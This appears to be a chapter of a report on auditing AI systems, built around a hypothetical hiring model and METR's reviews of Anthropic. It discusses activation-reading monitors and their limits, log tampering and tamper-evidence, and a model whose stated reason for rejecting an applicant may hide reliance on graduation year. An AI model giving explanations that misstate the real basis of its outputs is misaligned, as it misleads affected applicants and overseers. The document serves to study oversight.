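Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model. Lindsey says that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Turning activations into text is one of the more promising parts of that work. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a first line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

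Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute takes much the same view. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research. Taylor's summary describes written reasoning as the most informative signal currently available, and white-box methods as a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to replace it. Simple probes are the exception, since some companies have begun to use them in production. The institute's December primer on monitoring, *Technical primer* (2026), adds that the limits of many of these techniques are poorly understood.

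### Whether anything remains from August

Even a perfect tool for reading a model's activations would need a record of them, but servers normally discard activations after finishing a request. Henry argues that keeping all of them isn't feasible.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose M-1 has 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. That comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 3.9 gigabytes for a 3,000-token application, compared with about 12 kilobytes for the application's text. At 10,000 applications a year, the provider would have to store 39 terabytes a year for this one customer. Keeping a single layer's numbers for the last token before the score would take only 16 kilobytes per application, but someone would have to choose the right layer in advance. A provider could also run a few probes during each request and log their readings, but these would help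 only with the questions those probes cover.

The alternative is to recompute the activations. The provider feeds the recorded input and output back through the model, which computes activations for each token without choosing new tokens. In one respect this is easier than replaying the decision, where the model may pick different words. The random draws no longer matter because the recorded text already contains their results, and rounding differences change the activations slightly but not the text.

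The provider would still need:

- the exact text that M-1 processed, including any instructions the provider added and the full reasoning, not a summary
- the weights as they were on 20 August
- the serving software of that date, or something close to it, since a change in numerical precision would shift the values
- a reading tool that works on those weights, because a probe trained on one model may not work on its successor

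None of the known changes in the hiring example affected the weights, so M-1's provider could probably do this in November if it had kept the full text. This won't always be possible, since METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Taylor's summary recommends that developers keep the logs needed to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, and for this purpose they would need to keep the weights too.

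### The comparison with human decision-makers

A sceptic might ask why an audit needs records of the state behind an output. If a recruiter had rejected an applicant without any software, nobody would demand a record of the recruiter's brain activity. People are also unreliable witnesses to their own reasons, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Courts still reach decisions by looking at what people did, what they wrote at the time and how they treated others.

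Much of the law applies regardless of mental state. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. The four-fifths criterion is also based on effects, so a system that advances women at 0.70 times the rate for men fails it, whatever M-1 computed.

A model is in some ways easier to investigate than a recruiter, because an auditor can give it the same CV 20 times with and without a career gap. A recruiter would remember the CV, so the same test wouldn't give reliable results. A regulator who replays an application with an earlier graduation year and finds that the score drops has strong evidence about the system, and can act on it without examining the model's internal activations.

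This objection is right about most of what a regulator has to decide, but recruiters and models differ in a few ways. A recruiter, unlike a model, can give evidence under oath and face consequences for lying. People also have a fair idea of how other people generalise. Someone who has treated older applicants decently for ten years will probably treat the next one decently, whereas a model may behave well on every familiar case and oddly on an unfamiliar one. A bad rule that one recruiter follows affects the applicants that recruiter sees, while the same rule in M-1 could affect applicants at every firm that rents it.

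Some legal questions also concern the process. Casper and colleagues note that in the EU, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may entitle them to a remedy. They also cite a report in which NIST, the US standards agency, says that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output. If the firm tells the applicant that the reason was "little recent experience" but M-1 relied on the graduation year, the explanation is false, even if the firm would have been entitled to reject the applicant for lack of experience.

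For the questions in the hiring example, the internal state matters to different degrees:

| Question | Does the internal state matter? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system advance women at four fifths of the rate for men? | No | A count of decisions |
| Did a recruiter with authority review the rejection? | No | The trace and the firm's staff records |
| Did the firm mean to exclude older applicants? | Rarely | Prompts, emails and testimony from staff |
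| Does the graduation year affect scores? | It can help | Replays with the year changed |
| Is "little recent experience" the true reason? | Yes | Replays, then activations if the provider can recompute them |
| Could the system treat some untested group differently? | Yes | Further tests, the weights and the training data |

The third row concerns the intentions of people at the firm. If a manager wrote a prompt telling M-1 to favour "digital natives", the prompt is better evidence of those intentions than anything inside the model. A signal for age in M-1's activations wouldn't show that anyone at the firm meant to exclude people.

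The fifth row is the most awkward, because the firm may have to give a reason it can't fully verify. It could instead tell the applicant how often the system rejected the application in replays with and without the career gap. That wouldn't fully explain the decision, but it would be accurate and give the applicant something specific to challenge.

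## Weighing the evidence and wording the opinion

By November, an auditor of the hiring firm will have conflicting evidence. The replays differ from the August score, the managers' account of the system may not match its logs, and the provider may not have answered any questions. Before writing a conclusion, the auditor has to decide how much to trust each piece of evidence.

### Who made the record and who else can check it

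Financial auditors use rules of thumb from International Standard on Auditing 500 to judge evidence. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is a document rather than a spoken remark. A company's internal records are more reliable if the company has good controls over who can write and change them. Under a companion standard, auditors must ask managers for written statements but can't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own.

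Suppose the auditor wants to know how many applications the system scored in August. From weakest to strongest, the evidence might be:

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor has | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The head of recruitment remembers "about 900" | Poor memory, or an interest in the answer |
| Internal log | 840 entries | The firm writes and stores the log |
| Auditor's own test | 20 marked applications sent in November, all of which appear in the log | The logging may have worked differently in August |
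| Outside record | The provider's invoice for August lists 872 requests | The provider may bill retries separately |

The auditor should get the invoice from the provider, because the firm could alter a copy. How the auditor ranks the evidence also depends on the question. For example, an invoice is good evidence of how many requests the firm sent, but it is no evidence of bias.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, partly on the basis of a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey showed little, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but METR's own tests supported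 it, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence for it inadequate. Auditors should judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the company has supported it well, since a claim can be true even when the company's evidence for it is poor.

### Protecting a log from later changes

An internal log is better evidence if the auditor can rule out later edits. One way is the hash chain described earlier, in which each entry's code depends on the code before it. A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Add the entry's number to the previous code, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits. Three entries from 20 August would give:

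| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score 41 | 37 × (41 + 0) = 1,517 | 517 |
| 2. Recruiter approves at 10:55 | 37 × (1055 + 517) = 58,164 | 164 |
| 3. Rejection email sent at 10:58 | 37 × (1058 + 164) = 45,214 | 214 |

Suppose an employee later changes the score to 21 to make the rejection look less marginal. The auditor recomputes the first code, gets 777 instead of 517, and finds the edit. A more careful employee would also replace the codes with 777, 784 and 154, and the chain would look valid again. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original last code, 214, stored where the employee couldn't reach it. The firm could send its last code to an outside timestamping service every evening, which would protect all the earlier entries.

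The toy hash is easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible codes. For example, a score of 1,041 would also give 517. SHA-256, a standard hash, has about $10^{77}$ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a code:

1. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have.
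2. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for the code 214.
3. The auditor uses the public key to check the signature. It fits 214 but not 154, and nobody can make a valid signature for 154 without the private key.

If the firm holds the private key used to sign its log chain, its staff can alter the chain and sign it again. A timestamping service's signature is therefore better evidence than the firm's.

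Hardware attestation uses signatures to identify the software on a server, such as the one that runs M-1:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and the model's weights if the provider has arranged this.
3. The customer sends a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number and the hash together. The new number stops the provider from passing off an old report as current.
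5. The customer checks the signature against the certificate, then compares the hash with the one from the day of the audit.

If M-1's provider had offered this and the firm had saved the reports, a change to the serving software in May would have produced a different hash. The firm would have known to test again, but not how the change affected bias. It would also have needed proof that its requests went to the server that produced the reports.

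### Missing entries and false ones

A valid chain with an outside copy of its last code shows that nobody has altered the entries up to that point. It doesn't show that the software stored every event, or that each entry was true when written. For example, if the firm's software records "recruiter approves" whenever 13 minutes pass without an objection, the entry is false but the chain is still valid.

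The auditor has to check the log against outside records. Comparing a sample of entries with the emails that applicants received would help show whether the entries are true, and comparing totals would help show whether any are missing. In the August example, the invoice lists 872 requests and the log has 840 entries, so 32 requests are unaccounted for. An auditor who checked only the 20 marked applications could easily miss a gap of this size. If the software failed to log 3.7% of requests at random, all 20 would still appear in the log about 47% of the time.

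The auditor can then work out whether the gap matters. Suppose the 840 logged decisions cover 420 men and 420 women, and the system advanced 210 of the men and 185 of the women. The ratio is 185/210, or 0.88. If all the missing requests were rejections of women, it would be

$$\frac{185/(420+32)}{210/420}\approx 0.82$$

No other mix of missing decisions would make the figure noticeably lower, so the system met the 0.80 criterion in August either way. If 60 requests were missing, the worst case would be about 0.77, and the log couldn't show whether the system met the criterion, even if nobody had altered it.

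### Assurance levels and the frequency of reviews

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop frontier models:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
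- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

On this scale, no present-day audit of a frontier developer can exclude the possibility that the company seriously misled the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to review different things at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough periodic review is enough. A new release or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and software should continuously monitor configurations and the behaviour of the service that customers use. At the hiring firm, this could mean checking once a year whether recruiters have the authority to overrule a score, running the CV test after every prompt edit, and checking M-1's responses daily.

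According to the paper, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each should state its assumptions and conditions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The March auditors could have attached separate conditions to the bias ratio and to their findings about recruiters' authority, so that a new prompt would cause only the conclusion about the bias ratio to lapse.

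Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but readers should consider it when weighing them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an unusually well-documented opinion, based on internal data, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts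 for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising either. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous about the doubling.

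Readers can see only part of the basis for this. The main published measure is a composite of benchmark scores. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. As Brinsa points out, the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models.

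In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might still disagree with METR.

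METR gave no conclusion on how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. It had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

Internal access let METR compare a public statement with the private version. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private report put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's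 early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the August statement would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can inspect a financial auditor's working papers, but no comparable body checks METR's reading of the redacted evidence. Defenders of the redactions could point out that investors don't see those working papers either, though financial auditors also work to common standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, and would give company boards and some regulators the full reports. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

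### Access, independence and cost

The terms of access can vary a great deal, even between one evaluator and one company:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.
- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the text of the summary.
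- For a review published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither.
- For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

"METR reviewed it" is a poor description of the evidence behind a claim, because a reader also needs to know what METR saw and who controlled the final text.

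Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gives up its veto and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better for readers than the ones behind the November assessment. Anthropic compares them to the way regulators place inspectors inside large banks, but unlike a bank, a company that invites evaluators in may be able to end their access.

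METR took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which also bears on its independence. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In the announcement, Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord will face the same questions about independence.

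The hiring firm chose and paid its own auditors, as companies commonly do for financial audits. Such auditors know that a client who dislikes the result may hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Cost is another objection. METR's assessment took more than 27 person-weeks to answer one main question about one company, and during that time Anthropic published system cards for two new models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Few firms that rent a model could pay for an investigation like this. The hiring firm doesn't need one, since its bias test takes only 2,000 short requests, but it does need to know about changes to M-1's serving software. An auditor could check those changes once for all M-1's customers, and the provider could spread the cost among the customers.

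### Assurance and the kinds of opinion

Accountants give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reach high but not absolute confidence and writes a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the system met the criterion". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and writes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the system failed to meet the criterion. A hurried reader may mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

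Neither is a percentage. The 95% confidence interval for the March ratio, for example, does not account for the possibility that the firm showed the auditors a different system.

The auditor's conclusion can also take several forms. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means that the claim holds in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that it holds except for a stated problem. If the problem affects the whole conclusion, the auditor gives an adverse opinion when the evidence shows that the claim is wrong, and a disclaimer, which is a refusal to give an opinion, when there isn't enough evidence to tell. For the claim that the system met the four-fifths criterion in August, the choice might look like this:

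| What the auditor finds in November | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The log has 32 requests missing, and the ratio is at least 0.82 in the worst case | Unqualified, with a note about the gap |
| The log has 60 requests missing, and the ratio could be as low as 0.77 | Qualified: met the criterion, except for the possible effect of the missing requests |
| The log is complete, and the ratio is 0.70 | Adverse |
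| The firm has deleted the August log and nobody tested the system that month | Disclaimer |

A regulator can conclude from a disclaimer that the firm can't support its claim, but not that the system was biased. Being unable to support it may be a problem in itself if the law required the firm to keep the records. An auditor who depends on the firm for next year's fee has an obvious reason to issue a qualified ("except for") opinion instead.

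### An opinion on the hiring system

For the test of 1 March, the auditors could have written:

> In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, the firm's hiring system met the four-fifths criterion for women compared with men on 1 March, for CVs like those we tested. The system consisted of model M-1 as its provider served it that day, the prompt and filter of 20 January, the memory search and vacancy lookup, a randomness setting of 0.2, and a memory containing 212 comments from recruiters. We submitted 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The system advanced 500 under men's names and 460 under women's, a ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95; the criterion requires at least 0.80). A woman's name lowered an applicant's chances, though not by enough to fail the criterion. We did not test for bias by race or age, or examine the effect of career gaps,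 the recruiters' final decisions or the provider's servers, and we give no opinion on any individual application. The firm chose and paid us. This opinion ends after twelve months, or earlier if the firm changes the model, prompt, filter, settings or tools, if the memory exceeds 300 comments, or if the provider announces a change to M-1 or a check of its responses detects one.

A worse auditor might have written:

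> We have independently audited the firm's AI hiring system and certify that it is fair and free of gender bias. We confirmed from tamper-proof logs that recruiters review every decision. We are 95% certain that the system treats all applicants equally and complies with employment law. This certificate is valid until 1 March next year.

Almost none of the second version follows from the test. The auditors measured one ratio for two groups, and their own figures show that a woman's name was a disadvantage. The 95% comes from an interval for that ratio and doesn't measure equal treatment or compliance with the law. Even an unaltered log can't show that a recruiter properly reviewed each decision. The certificate also doesn't identify the model, prompt or memory, so a regulator couldn't tell from it that the firm was using a different system by August.

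The firm might object that the careful version expires too soon to be useful. The memory grew from 212 comments on 1 March to 655 on 20 August. At a steady rate, it would have passed 300 in early April, five weeks after the test and before the provider or the firm changed anything else. The auditors could have reduced this problem by repeating the test with several hundred invented comments added to the memory. If the ratio had barely moved, they could have set the limit at 600 comments. The opinion would then probably have lasted until the provider changed its service in May, if a daily check had caught that change, or otherwise until the firm edited its prompt on 10 June.
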